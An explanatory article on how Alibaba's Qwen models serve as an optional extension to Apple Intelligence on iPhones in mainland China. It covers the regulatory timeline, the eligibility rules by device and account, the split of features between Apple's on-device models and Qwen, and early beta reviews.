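# How Qwen fits into Apple Intelligence features on Apple devices in China

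## What has been released in China, on which devices and for whom

Apple Intelligence is the set of generative AI features that Apple builds into the operating systems of its phones, tablets and computers. Users can rewrite or summarize text, translate phone calls live, remove strangers from the background of photographs, or ask about whatever the camera is pointing at. Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese) is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, which also has a chatbot app of the same name. In mainland China, Apple's own models run the built-in features, and users can choose to send requests to Qwen, much as users elsewhere can send them to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

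As of 8 December 2026, Apple Intelligence was not yet available to ordinary iPhone owners in China. Apple has set the release for December, with iOS 27.3, the next update to the iPhone's operating system. On 7 December it gave developers a release candidate, the build that becomes the public version if testers find nothing seriously wrong. A release candidate was still the newest build a day later, when Caruana (2026) wrote *Apple seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 release candidates*. Apple Intelligence in China had also been in the headlines in July 2026, when it appeared on a regulator's list and Alibaba issued a statement, but no feature reached the public that month.

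Much of what follows depends on whether a model runs on the phone or on a server. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, adjusted by training on text and images, and a computer produces each answer by doing repeated arithmetic with them. A small model fits in a phone's memory and can run on the phone's own chip, which is called on-device computing. The user's message or photograph doesn't have to leave the phone, but the model's size limits what it can do. A large model needs servers in a data centre, so the phone sends the request over the internet and a server sends back the answer. That answer may well be better, but the user's content has passed through somebody else's computer.

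In the mainland version, the work is largely split between Apple's models on the iPhone and Qwen in the cloud. *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), reports that Apple adapted its on-device models for mainland users, while Qwen handles requests that need wider knowledge or more elaborate writing. Constantin's *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (2026) also reports that the features run on Apple's models, and that users can call Qwen in the assistant Siri, the text-editing feature Writing Tools and the camera feature Visual Intelligence. Both accounts rest on Apple's announcement, so they reflect the company's description of its own product. That description is still more precise than headlines such as China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). The China Daily article itself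 describes an optional connection that asks the user's permission before sending a question, document or image to Qwen. "Qwen-powered" is accurate for those requests but not for the tool that erases people from photographs, which according to ifanr works entirely on the iPhone with Apple's model.

### From the unveiling to the release candidate

- June 2024: Apple unveils Apple Intelligence.
- October 2024: the first features reach iPhones in the United States, with iOS 18.1.
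- February 2025: Bloomberg reports that Apple will work with Alibaba in China.
- 30 March 2026: the features appear on some iPhones in China by mistake, and Apple withdraws them.
- 15 July 2026: China's internet regulator announces the registration of Apple Intelligence, and Qwen's part in it becomes public.
- 31 October 2026: Apple announces the mainland features and a December release.
- 4 November 2026: developers in China can turn the features on in a test version of iOS 27.3.
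- 7 December 2026: Apple issues the release candidate of iOS 27.3.

In California the announcement fell on 30 October and the test version on 3 November, so American reports carry those dates.

The long gap after October 2024 arose because Apple could not legally release the features in mainland China without an approved domestic AI provider, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*. Bloomberg named Alibaba as the partner in February 2025. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* summarizes Bloomberg's report, which said that Apple's own models would stay on the device. A launch looked near, since Apple had just said that it would support more languages by April 2025, and some observers hoped that China would be included. iOS 18.4 added Chinese as a language, but users in China still had to wait, according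 to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence finally rolls out in China*.

On 30 March 2026, people in China began to find Apple Intelligence listed as available and active in their iPhone settings. In *Apple Intelligence rolling out now in China, per user reports*, Christoffel considered whether this was an accident or a test, but concluded that the sightings were too widespread and that the features had launched. It was unclear which software version they required. Christoffel thought it was iOS 26.4, while one well-known leaker had seen the features after installing the first developer beta of iOS 26.5. Mark Gurman, Bloomberg's Apple reporter, then wrote that the release was a mistake. Apple removed the features, and two sites that had covered the apparent launch added the correction to their stories.

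iphonewalle's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026) relays Gurman's reasons for thinking the March launch was accidental. He said Apple would not bring AI to China without an announcement, or in the middle of the night there. He also noted that the version that went live used Google for reverse image search, whereas the version Apple announced in October uses Baidu, the Chinese search company. What people saw on their phones in March is therefore poor evidence of what the mainland version contains. The use of Google is also a little hard to reconcile with Gurman's other statement, that the features had been ready for months and were only waiting for regulators. Perhaps Apple had a finished Chinese configuration and switched on a different one by accident, but nobody outside the company has explained the discrepancy.

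On 15 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had registered seven AI services that run on smartphones. They included Apple Intelligence, Huawei's Xiaoyi and OPPO's AndesGPT, as TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported the same day. MacRumors described the registration as a clearance in *Apple Intelligence cleared to launch in China* (2026). In October, *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) called it an initial clearance and reported that Apple needed a further one before it could offer the features to consumers.

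Two later events confirm that nothing had launched. On 8 August, a Chinese-language guide for Mac users appeared on Apple's support site, saying that Apple Intelligence could work with Qwen, but it soon disappeared. According to TechNode's *Apple says mainland China has not launched Qwen integration* (2026), Apple's customer service told Chinese journalists that the feature had not launched in the mainland and that staff had received no notice of a new project. Customer service staff probably wouldn't know Apple's plans, but they would know about a feature that customers were already using. Then, in mid-September, Apple released iOS 27 worldwide, and mainland iPhones got the update without Apple Intelligence. *苹果iOS 27正式版推送！iPhone 11也能升*, published by the Chinese portal 中华网 (2026), noted that the mainland release notes did not mention Apple Intelligence and that its launch date was still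 unknown.

Bloomberg reported on 14 October that Apple was aiming for a December launch. A day later, Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, told ifanr during a visit to Shanghai that the company had approval to offer a first group of core features in China. Apple made its formal announcement on 31 October and released the first test version on 4 November. Developers in China could turn on Apple Intelligence from that day once they had updated their phones, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026). The first public beta of iOS 27.3, which volunteers can install without a developer account, came out on 5 November, according to Levytam's *Apple Releases First Public Betas of iOS 27.3* (2026).

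People in China have been using a beta, or trial, version since November. The release candidate, the last step before the final version, has the build number 24C65 and followed three developer betas, according to Levytam (2026) in *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates*. Hardy (2026), in *Here's when Apple will launch iOS 27.3*, expected the final version within days. *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on the Chinese portal ifeng, predicted a release in the week after 8 December if no major fault turned up. That estimate is based on Apple's usual pattern of updates, and Apple itself has committed only to December.

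### iPhones now, other devices after approval

In July, Alibaba said Qwen would become part of Apple Intelligence in China on the iPhone (iOS), iPad (iPadOS), Mac (macOS) and Vision Pro headset (visionOS). Apple's announcement in October covered only the iPhone. The other platforms will follow once Apple has the necessary approvals, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026). ifanr reports that Apple has given no date for them.

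The two statements are consistent if Alibaba was describing the whole partnership and Apple only the first release. Counterpoint Research's *Apple AI in China competition heats up* reads them in roughly this way. The July permission refers to "mobile", which Counterpoint interprets as the iPhone. It expects Apple to bring the iPad, Mac and headset versions later, because Apple wants the same features to work across all its products. The Mac guide that appeared and disappeared in August also supports this reading, since someone at Apple had evidently written instructions for using Qwen on a Mac. Alibaba has kept to the broader wording. In October its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that Qwen would be "deeply integrated into experiences across the Apple ecosystem", and China Daily printed this in the same article as the news that only iPhones would get the first features. Someone who buys a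 Mac in Beijing in December 2026 will not be able to use Qwen through Apple Intelligence on it.

Apple issued release candidates of iPadOS 27.3 and iOS 27.3 together, so iPads in China will presumably receive an update with the same number as the iPhone's. The matching number does not mean that the iPad update includes the mainland AI features.

Among iPhones, these models qualify:

- iPhone 15 Pro and iPhone 15 Pro Max
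- iPhone 16 models and later
- iPhone Air
- iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone

The list of supported devices is the same as in other countries. It excludes the standard iPhone 15 and all older iPhones because, according to ifanr, they have too little memory to run Apple's models on the phone itself. iOS 27 installs on phones as old as the iPhone 11 and the second-generation iPhone SE, so many people in China will be able to update to iOS 27.3 without getting any of the Apple Intelligence features.

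People who already own one of the listed phones will not need a new one. Apple writes on its support page *Get started with the next generation of Apple Intelligence* that devices bought before the mainland launch will be able to activate the features once they are available. According to Apple, the full international set needs up to 14 GB of free space on the iPhone Duo, the iPhone Air and the iPhone 17 Pro and later Pro models, and up to 8 GB on other iPhones. The mainland set is smaller and may need less.

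Under the mainland rules, the features work only if the phone and Siri are both set to English or Simplified Chinese. Internationally, Apple lists sixteen languages, including Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Mainland users will get what Apple calls a "core set" of Apple Intelligence. It includes Writing Tools, live translation, summaries of notifications and email, photo clean-up and Visual Intelligence. It leaves out Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant Apple presented in June 2026, and the other features Apple introduced with it. Apple says new features will stay out of China "while Apple works through regulatory requirements", so the same phone will probably have different software in China and the United States for some time.

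### Who falls under the mainland rules

Which of the two sets a phone offers depends on where the phone was sold, where its user is and which Apple account is on it. ifanr reports three conditions, and any one of them is enough to put a device on the mainland version:

1. The device is a mainland model, meaning one sold in mainland China.
2. The user is in mainland China and has signed in with an Apple account whose billing address is there.
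3. The user is in mainland China and the device has no Apple account signed in.

ifanr gives these as rules it has learned of, without quoting a document, so they deserve a check against what Apple itself has published. Apple's support page, in its wording of early November 2026, still describes the time before the launch, and it sets out who cannot use Apple Intelligence. The features do not work on devices bought in mainland China. On devices bought elsewhere, they do not work if the user is in mainland China and the account's country or region is mainland China too. These are ifanr's first two conditions, with "country or region" in place of "billing address". The people whom Apple now shuts out are, it seems, the people who will get the mainland version after the release.

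The third condition is not on that page and comes only from ifanr's report. It is plausible, because Apple has only the location to go by when a phone has no account, and treating the phone as a mainland one is the cautious choice.

Apple's page and ifanr's list both include some phones bought abroad under the mainland rules. A narrower account from February 2025 is still in circulation. Bloomberg reported then, according to BGR's summary, that the requirement to use local models applied only to devices bought in China, and that anyone who had bought an iPhone, iPad or Mac overseas would keep the original version.

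An iPhone bought in Chengdu and carried to Paris stays on the mainland version, because the first condition does not mention location or account. ifanr states explicitly that the mainland set still applies when the user travels. This reading better fits Apple's statement that Apple Intelligence keeps working when people travel to other regions. There is a little room for doubt, because Apple also promises owners of such devices a core set of features "in that region", which, read strictly, might mean that the features stop at the border.

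Reports from before the mainland version also suggest that taking a Chinese device abroad does not make it an international one. When iOS 18.4 expanded Apple Intelligence in 2025, some users could not find it in their settings, and 9to5Mac linked the problem to devices bought in China. A few months later, in the Apple forum thread *Apple Intelligence on Devices Purchased in China, Used Abroad* (2025), a user reported the same problem with a MacBook Air bought in mainland China. The user had moved to Singapore and changed the region in both the system settings and the account, but Apple Intelligence was still missing. The top-ranked reply attributed this to a hardware restriction on devices distributed in China. A forum reply is not Apple policy, and the device was a Mac, but the report is consistent with Apple's published rule. If the restriction is tied to the hardware, it should also apply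 to a mainland iPhone resold to someone outside China.

An iPhone bought in the United States and signed in to a US account keeps the international version when used in Shanghai. None of the three conditions applies, since being in China is not enough when the phone and the account both come from elsewhere. One participant in a Chinese-language thread on Apple's forum, *iPhone 的 Apple 账户从中区切换至美区可以使用Apple Intelligence吗*, reports the same for a MacBook bought outside the mainland and signed in to a non-mainland account. The user may still lose the ChatGPT link, because Apple offers it only in regions where OpenAI offers ChatGPT, and mainland China is not one of them. By ifanr's rules, the user does not get the mainland version's link to Qwen either.

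If the owner signs out of the US account and leaves the phone without one, the third condition applies and the phone should switch to the mainland version. This is the only case for which Apple's page gives no guidance.

The same American phone, used in Shanghai with a mainland account, meets the second condition. Under the rules Apple published before the launch, Apple Intelligence does not work on it. After the release, it should have the mainland set of features, with Apple's models on the phone and Qwen on request. Going by Bloomberg's February 2025 report, it would have had the international version.

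It is less clear what happens when the user takes that phone back to Chicago with the mainland account still on it. The second condition requires the user to be in mainland China, so it should stop applying when they leave. But ifanr's sentence about travel covers everyone to whom the mainland version applies, without distinguishing phones sold in China from phones covered because of an account. Read literally, it means the phone would stay on the mainland version in Chicago. According to Apple's November page, such a phone is blocked only while the user is in the mainland, which supports the first reading. However, Apple wrote that page before there was a mainland version, and may settle the point differently when it revises the page for the release.

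## What Qwen does in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence

Qwen is an optional extension of Apple Intelligence in mainland China that users can access through Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. Other Apple Intelligence features work without it. Live translation, photo clean-up and notification summaries, for example, run on Apple's models. Without Qwen, users can't get answers to questions that are too hard for Siri, generate text or images from a prompt, or ask a chatbot about what the camera is pointing at.

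The table shows whose model each feature uses in the first release. The list of features comes mainly from *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), a report on the first test version by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the portal ifeng.

| Feature | Whose model does the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Siri: everyday questions, alarms, settings | Apple | ifanr: Siri passes on only what suits Qwen better |
| Siri: harder questions, and questions about photos, PDFs and presentations | Qwen, if the user agrees | China Daily, from Apple's announcement |
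| Writing Tools: rewriting, proofreading, summarizing | Apple | Constantin, from Apple's announcement |
| Writing Tools: text from a prompt ("Compose with Qwen") | Qwen | China Daily |
| Writing Tools: images from a prompt ("Compose with Qwen") | Alibaba, probably Tongyi Wanxiang | Inference from the phone permits |
| Visual Intelligence: questions ("Ask Qwen") | Qwen | China Daily |
| Visual Intelligence: translation of text in view | Probably Apple | Constantin's general statement |
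| Visual Intelligence: image search | Baidu by default | ifanr |
| Live translation in Messages, FaceTime and Phone | Apple, on the phone | ifanr |
| Photos: Clean Up | Apple, on the phone | ifanr |
| Photos: search in everyday language, memory films | Apple | Constantin's general statement |
| Genmoji (emoji made from a description) | Apple | Constantin |
| Mail: summaries, suggested replies, priority messages | Apple | Constantin's general statement |
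| Notifications: summaries, priority sorting, a Focus mode that reduces interruptions | Apple | Constantin's general statement |
| Summaries of recordings in Notes and of phone calls | Apple | Constantin's general statement |

ifanr is specific about Clean Up and live translation, but the only evidence for many of the other Apple rows is Constantin's general sentence about Apple's own models. That sentence can't be exactly right, because the list that follows it includes Visual Intelligence, where one button leads to Qwen and another to Baidu. It is probably still right about summaries and Genmoji, since every account of Apple's announcement lists Qwen in the same three places and nowhere else.

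Constantin also reports that Apple trained a China-only model with Alibaba's help. This model would be one of Apple's own, separate from the Qwen extension, but it may be one reason people describe the whole package as Alibaba's.

### Harder questions in Siri

A request that ends up with Qwen starts like any other request to Siri:

1. The user speaks to Siri or types. On the test version, a double tap on the bar at the bottom of the screen opens the text field.
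2. Siri deals with the request itself if it can.
3. If Siri rates the question as better suited to Qwen, the phone asks for permission to pass it on.
4. A user who has not yet signed in has to do so.
5. The request goes to Alibaba's servers, and an answer comes back.

ifanr's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), a review of the first developer beta of iOS 27.3, followed these steps with a holiday plan. The reviewer told Siri about a four-day trip next month to Jiuzhaigou, a valley of lakes and waterfalls in Sichuan, and asked for an itinerary. Siri could not produce one, so a prompt appeared that asked for permission to use Qwen and added that this required signing in to a Qwen account. After the reviewer agreed, the answer took about seven or eight seconds.

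In the mainland version, Siri drops this kind of question if the user declines to use Qwen at the prompt, according to ifanr. It does not give a shorter answer of its own.

In the same review, Siri on its own handled simple everyday questions and plain instructions about settings, but roundabout phrasing confused it, and it could not carry out two tasks given in one sentence. DoNews' *一文看清楚*, which summarizes a hands-on report by the Chinese outlet APPSO, says Siri can follow a user who asks for a seven o'clock alarm, then changes the time to half past eight and adds a label in the same request. The two accounts are compatible, since correcting an alarm is still only one task.

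Qwen does not help much with failures of that sort. It can write about a trip, but none of the reports describe it changing settings or moving information between apps on the phone. Functions that need deep access to the system or knowledge of the user's personal affairs belong to Siri AI, and ifanr notes that they are missing from the mainland beta, even though Siri can now use Qwen.

Users can also ask about a selected photo, PDF or presentation, according to China Daily, and the phone again asks for permission first. The same document can go to Apple's model or to Qwen, depending on how the user makes the request. Someone who selects a few paragraphs of a contract and taps "summarize" in Writing Tools is using Apple's model. If the same person asks Siri what notice period the PDF sets, and agrees to the prompt, Qwen processes the file. Neither hands-on account reports results from testing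 a document, so it is unknown how well Qwen handles files such as a long scanned contract.

### When the task moves to the Qwen app

In July, TechNode reported that users would be able to reach Qwen's abilities "without switching between apps". Users can stay in Siri when they ask questions, but APPSO found that some tasks can take them out of it. For shopping, sending a parcel or planning travel, users could switch to the Qwen app and continue there, according to DoNews. The app can use connected services, including Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, the courier SF Express and the transport company Hello (哈啰).

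Siri passes the user to Alibaba's app rather than acting within the phone itself, and the app deals with the shop or the courier. The user presumably needs the Qwen app installed, although DoNews does not say so.

Both reviews cover travel planning. ifanr got an itinerary within seconds, while APPSO could continue to the Qwen app. Neither review explains the difference. Siri may show a short answer and also offer the app to people who want to book something, or the wording of the request may determine which happens. If the first explanation is right, a thin answer in Siri matters less, because users can open the fuller service with one tap. It would also mean that Siri regularly sends users to Alibaba's app.

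### Signing in

According to ifanr, users can sign in with a Qwen account, which also makes their request history available in the Qwen app. They can instead sign in through Apple with one tap and turn on Hide My Email, which gives Alibaba a substitute email address rather than their real one.

The Mac guide that Apple briefly posted in August mentioned only the first way, saying that people had to sign in to their own Qwen account, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026). Apple may have added the second way afterwards. Or little may have changed, because signing in to a service through Apple normally creates an account with that service. The user would then have a Qwen account either way, and the prompt that ifanr saw in November, which asked for a Qwen account, would be accurate for both.

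People apparently have to sign in to use Qwen from Siri. The August guide and the November prompt both required signing in, and no report describes an anonymous mode. Baptista, who covered the August guide for Reuters, wrote that users also had to activate the extension before using Qwen through Siri or Writing Tools.

### Compose with Qwen

Writing Tools users mostly select existing text and have Apple's model correct it, shorten it or change its tone. With "Compose with Qwen" (千问创作), they instead describe what they want, on any subject, and Qwen writes it. DoNews mentions articles and emails as examples.

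In practice the two overlap. DoNews gives the example of an employee who wants to tell the boss that this month's targets are too high, and that either more people or fewer tasks are needed. Compose can turn this blunt complaint into a tactful report that keeps the main demand. Apple's model can also rewrite text in a friendly, professional or concise tone, but Compose lets the user state any aim, such as "keep the demand but don't make the boss angry".

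The overlap makes it easy to credit or blame the wrong company. ifanr used the friendly tone in Writing Tools to rewrite a curt message chasing someone for a late proposal, and found the result still rather stiff. This ordinary rewriting function uses Apple's model, but a reader who believes that Qwen powers everything would blame Alibaba. Nobody seems to have tried the same message in Compose, which would be a quick way to compare the two models.

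ifanr could open Writing Tools wherever there was a text field, including in third-party apps such as WeChat and the office apps Feishu and DingTalk. Compose should be available in the same places, since it is part of Writing Tools, but the reviewer was describing the rewriting functions.

### Images, without Image Playground

Image Playground, Apple's own app for making pictures, is not in any published list of features for the first mainland release. Apple Intelligence in China can still generate images in two ways, each provided by a different company.

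DoNews suggests describing a Genmoji as a panda in glowing sunglasses drinking an iced Americano. When a user types that description into the emoji keyboard, Apple's model makes a small picture to use in messages. The user can also type it into Compose with Qwen, which sends it to Alibaba's servers and returns a picture made there. The two functions look alike to the user, but only Compose with Qwen needs the extension and the sign-in.

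It is less certain which of Alibaba's models generates the picture. ifanr reports that in late September the permits for several mainland iPhones began to list three AI models: Apple Intelligence, Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen) and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image-generating model. Compose is the only function in the reports for which Apple would need an Alibaba image model, so the simplest explanation for the Wanxiang listing is that Qwen writes the text and Wanxiang makes the images.

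Wanxiang probably generates the images in Compose, but the evidence is not conclusive. Baptista describes Qwen as a family of models that can create both text and images, so Alibaba might not need Wanxiang for every picture. The permit entries, as ifanr reports them, also do not assign a model to a feature. Wanxiang could be doing something else, even Genmoji, although Constantin places Genmoji among the features that run on Apple's models. The button's name is weak evidence either way, since companies often use one brand name for several models.

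Apple appears to have kept the ChatGPT extension's functions as they were and changed the company that supplies them. According to MacRumors' *Everything Your iPhone Can Do With ChatGPT*, the extension has long been able to make images in Writing Tools in countries where Image Playground is also available, so Apple does not seem to have added Compose to make up for the missing Image Playground.

### Ask Qwen

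Visual Intelligence uses the camera, and the user opens it with the Camera Control button, the Action button or Control Center, according to ifanr. In the test version, the bottom of the screen then shows three choices, which DoNews lists as Ask, Translate and Search. Only Ask uses Qwen. Search goes to Baidu unless the user picks another app.

With Ask, the user points the camera at an object or scene and asks a question about it. ifanr photographed a skincare product and gives the example of asking what its main ingredients are and what they are for. DoNews describes pointing the camera at an English menu and asking which dishes would suit someone who doesn't eat seafood.

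On the menu, Translate would turn the names of the dishes into Chinese but leave the diner to work out which ones contain shrimp. Ask sends the image to Qwen, which has to read the menu, recognize the ingredients and identify the dishes with shrimp. A dish may well contain an ingredient that the menu does not mention, such as fish sauce, and then Qwen can only guess from the usual recipe. Neither publication reports how accurate the answers were, so asking the waiter is safer for a diner with an allergy.

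### Which Qwen models answer

Apple's partnership with Alibaba uses several Qwen models and will keep updating them as Alibaba develops new ones, according to unnamed "relevant channels" cited by ifanr. That is weaker evidence than an announcement, but the arrangement would be normal for such a service. A question about a photo needs a model that can process images, and a short factual question can go to a cheaper, faster model than a long essay does.

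The August guide for Macs did not name a model either. Baptista pointed this out in the week that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba called its most capable model to date. It has 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would take up about 1,200 gigabytes, while Apple's full international set of AI features needs at most 14. If Qwen3.8-Max is among the models behind the extension, it must be running on servers.

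Because the models run on servers, Alibaba can replace them without an iPhone update. The same question may get a better or worse answer in January than in November, even if the phone's software has not changed. For the same reason, users cannot tell from the name "Qwen" on the button whether they are getting Alibaba's best model. The Qwen app may use a different one.

### ChatGPT's role abroad

ifanr writes that Qwen has taken over the part that ChatGPT plays in the international version. The functions do match closely. Apple added ChatGPT with iOS 18.2, and MacRumors lists what it does: in Siri it answers complex questions, including questions about photos and documents, in Writing Tools it generates text and images, and in Visual Intelligence it helps identify objects and places. Each of these has a Qwen counterpart in the mainland version.

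Qwen and ChatGPT differ most clearly in their account requirements. According to Apple's *iPhone Användarhandbok*, the Swedish edition of its iOS 27 user guide, users can choose whether to sign in to ChatGPT under Settings > Siri > ChatGPT. People who don't sign in can still use ChatGPT, but it does not save their requests in its history. Connecting a free or paid account also brings additional features and more frequent access to advanced ones, according to MacRumors. Qwen, as far as the reports show, requires a sign-in before it answers anything. A user in Shanghai who wants to try one question therefore has to decide first which identity to give to Alibaba.

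Permission is harder to compare, because ChatGPT's rules depend on which Siri the user has. With the older Siri, users can turn off the Confirm Requests setting so that Siri sends requests to ChatGPT without asking each time. With Siri AI, according to OpenAI's help page, they cannot turn it off and must explicitly ask for ChatGPT before sending a prompt, photo or file. The mainland version has the older Siri, so it might have the same setting for Qwen. Apple's announcement, as reported by China Daily, promises that users will be asked but doesn't mention any way to stop the prompts. The settings in the final version will show whether users can turn them off.

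According to Apple's guide, Siri may still suggest setting up ChatGPT after a user turns it off, but a second switch stops those suggestions. Parents can also block the extension through Screen Time, the iPhone's system of usage limits. If Apple has carried these controls over to Qwen, users could turn off both Alibaba's service and the prompts to set it up, but no report on the mainland beta has covered this.

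Qwen is taking on a role that ChatGPT is partly losing elsewhere. Users abroad who have Siri AI must now ask for ChatGPT by name, while in China Siri offers to pass a question to Qwen whenever it is too hard for Siri to answer. Because Siri AI isn't available in China, more questions will probably be too hard, and Qwen may handle a larger share of questions than ChatGPT now does in the United States. Neither Apple nor Alibaba has published figures that would show whether this happens.

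### Tests on the first beta

The ifanr reviewer found the speed of the Jiuzhaigou answer acceptable, but not its content. The four-day plan gave only very brief suggestions for hotels and sights. The reviewer called it a very preliminary outline at most, and much worse than what the Qwen app produces when asked directly.

This is the most informative published test of Qwen inside Siri, though it consists of one question from one reviewer. It shows that the prompt appears, that refusing it ends the request, and that agreeing produces an answer from Qwen. A single observation is good evidence of this behavior because every phone with that beta has the same software. The time of seven or eight seconds is a rougher finding because it depends on the network and on how busy Alibaba's servers were in the first hours of the beta test. It could be quite different once millions of people have the update.

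The comparison with the Qwen app is weaker still. Longer answers tend to look better when the request is for an itinerary, so if Apple or Alibaba deliberately keeps Siri's answers short, they would look bad here but might look fine for a question about the boiling point of ethanol. The difference could also arise because the app uses a larger model, or because it searches the web for hotels and opening hours and the extension does not. Asking both the same twenty questions, and checking the facts in each answer as well as its length, would distinguish these explanations better than a single request for a Sichuan itinerary.

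APPSO tested the first developer beta on an iPhone 16 Pro. Besides the jump to the Qwen app, it reported no hallucinations (false statements presented confidently) from Apple Intelligence, according to DoNews. DoNews's summary doesn't include the number of questions asked. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that makes things up in a few answers out of a hundred will often show no noticeable errors in an afternoon of use.

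The phone became noticeably warm at normal room temperature, especially when the reviewer used the AI features one after another, and the Photos app occasionally crashed. We can't learn much about Qwen from either problem. Apple's models are the more likely source of the heat because they run on the phone's own chip, whereas the phone has little to compute while it waits for Alibaba's servers. The crashes happened while the reviewer was trying Clean Up, which is also Apple's.

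The two reviews are not fully independent, because APPSO is one of ifanr's own media brands and both outlets tested the beta within about a day of its release. Both found that Ask uses Qwen and Search goes to Baidu, which is still useful because it fits Apple's announcement. But their judgements of how good the answers are effectively come from one publisher.

Coverage of the later builds has been about dates and features. 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026) announced the third developer beta on 1 December. A week later, 凤凰网 listed the same three entry points for Qwen in its report on the release candidate, so Apple does not appear to have dropped or added any during the beta. Neither report describes asking Qwen a question. Alibaba could have improved the answers since ifanr asked about Jiuzhaigou, even without a new beta, and repeating that question on the release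 version would be an easy first check.

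## What Apple's own models do on the iPhone

The features that work without Qwen mostly run on Apple's own AI models, called Apple Foundation Models. The main one on the iPhone is a small language model. In its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple describes this model as good at summarizing and refining text but "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". It can shorten an email because the facts it needs are in the email. Planning four days in Jiuzhaigou requires facts about hotels and sights that a small model has little room to store, so it makes sense for Siri to offer that request to Qwen.

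### Fitting a language model into a phone

The iPhone's language model has about 3 billion parameters. At the common 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the model would take up 6 GB. An iPhone 15 Pro has only 8 GB of working memory for everything it does, so Apple compresses most of the parameters to 2 bits each.

Two bits can represent only four values. Apple uses −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scaling factor. If the factor is 0.4, the available values are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the phone stores a parameter of 0.37 as 0.2, the nearest one. Rounding billions of parameters this way only after training would badly damage the model, so Apple imitates the rounding during training. The model then learns parameters that still work together once they are rounded.

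Rounding makes training difficult because training consists of many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The training software then gets no signal about which direction is better. Apple therefore rounds the numbers when the model produces its answer, but calculates the next adjustment as if they hadn't been rounded.

The model's vocabulary table uses 4 bits per number. It has a row for each of the roughly 150,000 words and word fragments the model recognizes. The calculation below assumes that each row contains 2,048 numbers, a common length for models of this size.

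| Part of the model | Parameters | Bits each | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary table | 0.3 billion | 4 | 0.15 GB |
| Everything else | 2.7 billion | 2 | 0.67 GB |
| Total | 3 billion | | about 0.8 GB |

The model needs more memory while it is running. To process images, it uses an extra component with 300 million parameters, which would take 0.15 GB at 4 bits per parameter or 0.6 GB at 16 bits. It also keeps intermediate results for all the text it has processed, so a long report needs more memory than a short message. Apple stores these results at 8 bits, and the last 37.5% of the model's layers reuse the results from earlier layers. The total for a typical request is probably between 1 and 2 GB.

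*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, describes the compression differently, as palettization, in which each parameter points to an entry in a small table of shared values. It says reports of a uniform 2-bit scheme are mistaken. But Apple's own report gives 2 bits per parameter, and Apple is the better authority on its own model. The survey may be describing an earlier version of the model.

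Compression reduces quality somewhat, and a 3-billion-parameter model is not especially good at any single task even without it. Apple addresses both problems with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that it trains while leaving the main model unchanged. A layer of the main model might contain a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, about 4.2 million in all. An adapter adds two smaller grids, each 2,048 by 16, which together hold about 66,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original grid. The phone runs the input through both the original grid and the adapter, then adds the results. At that ratio, a full adapter for one task would take up less than 0.1 GB even at 16 bits per number.

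The phone can therefore keep one main model and switch adapters when the user changes tasks. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article on the 2025 models, lists summarizing, proofreading, replying to email and answering questions among the tasks Apple trained adapters for. Ten separate models would need about 8 GB, while one model with ten adapters needs less than 2 GB.

These compression figures date from 2025. In June 2026, Apple introduced a third generation of its models, whose standard on-device model, AFM 3 Core, again has 3 billion parameters. Apple's human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%. Apple has not said which generation the mainland version uses. A reviewer for ifanr described the mainland features as essentially those Apple first released abroad in 2024, but those features could run on newer models.

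### Why older iPhones don't qualify

Covebase's reference page *Apple Foundation Models* lists 8 GB of memory as the minimum for the on-device model. The iPhone 15 Pro has that much, while the standard iPhone 15 has 6 GB.

Either phone could hold a model that needs 1 or 2 GB, but the model has to share memory with the operating system, the app on the screen and the apps in the background. The model uses nearly all its parameters for every word it writes, so they have to be in memory at the same time. On a 6 GB phone, the system would often have to close other apps to make room, and users would notice when they went back to a half-written message or a web page. Memory is therefore a plausible reason for the cut-off, though a slower or more limited version might still have been possible.

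Other phones have similar limits. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each by 2026. Such a model takes up about 2 GB. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), which measured language models on Android, stopped at 9 billion parameters because larger models usually exceed a phone's memory. When that happens, the model fails to run or the phone has to move parts of it between memory and much slower storage.

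Apple has partly worked around this on its newest phones. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, but the phone keeps the full model in storage and loads only the parts that suit each request, between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. Storage is too slow to load different parts for every word, so the model selects them after processing the request and changes them only occasionally while generating the response.

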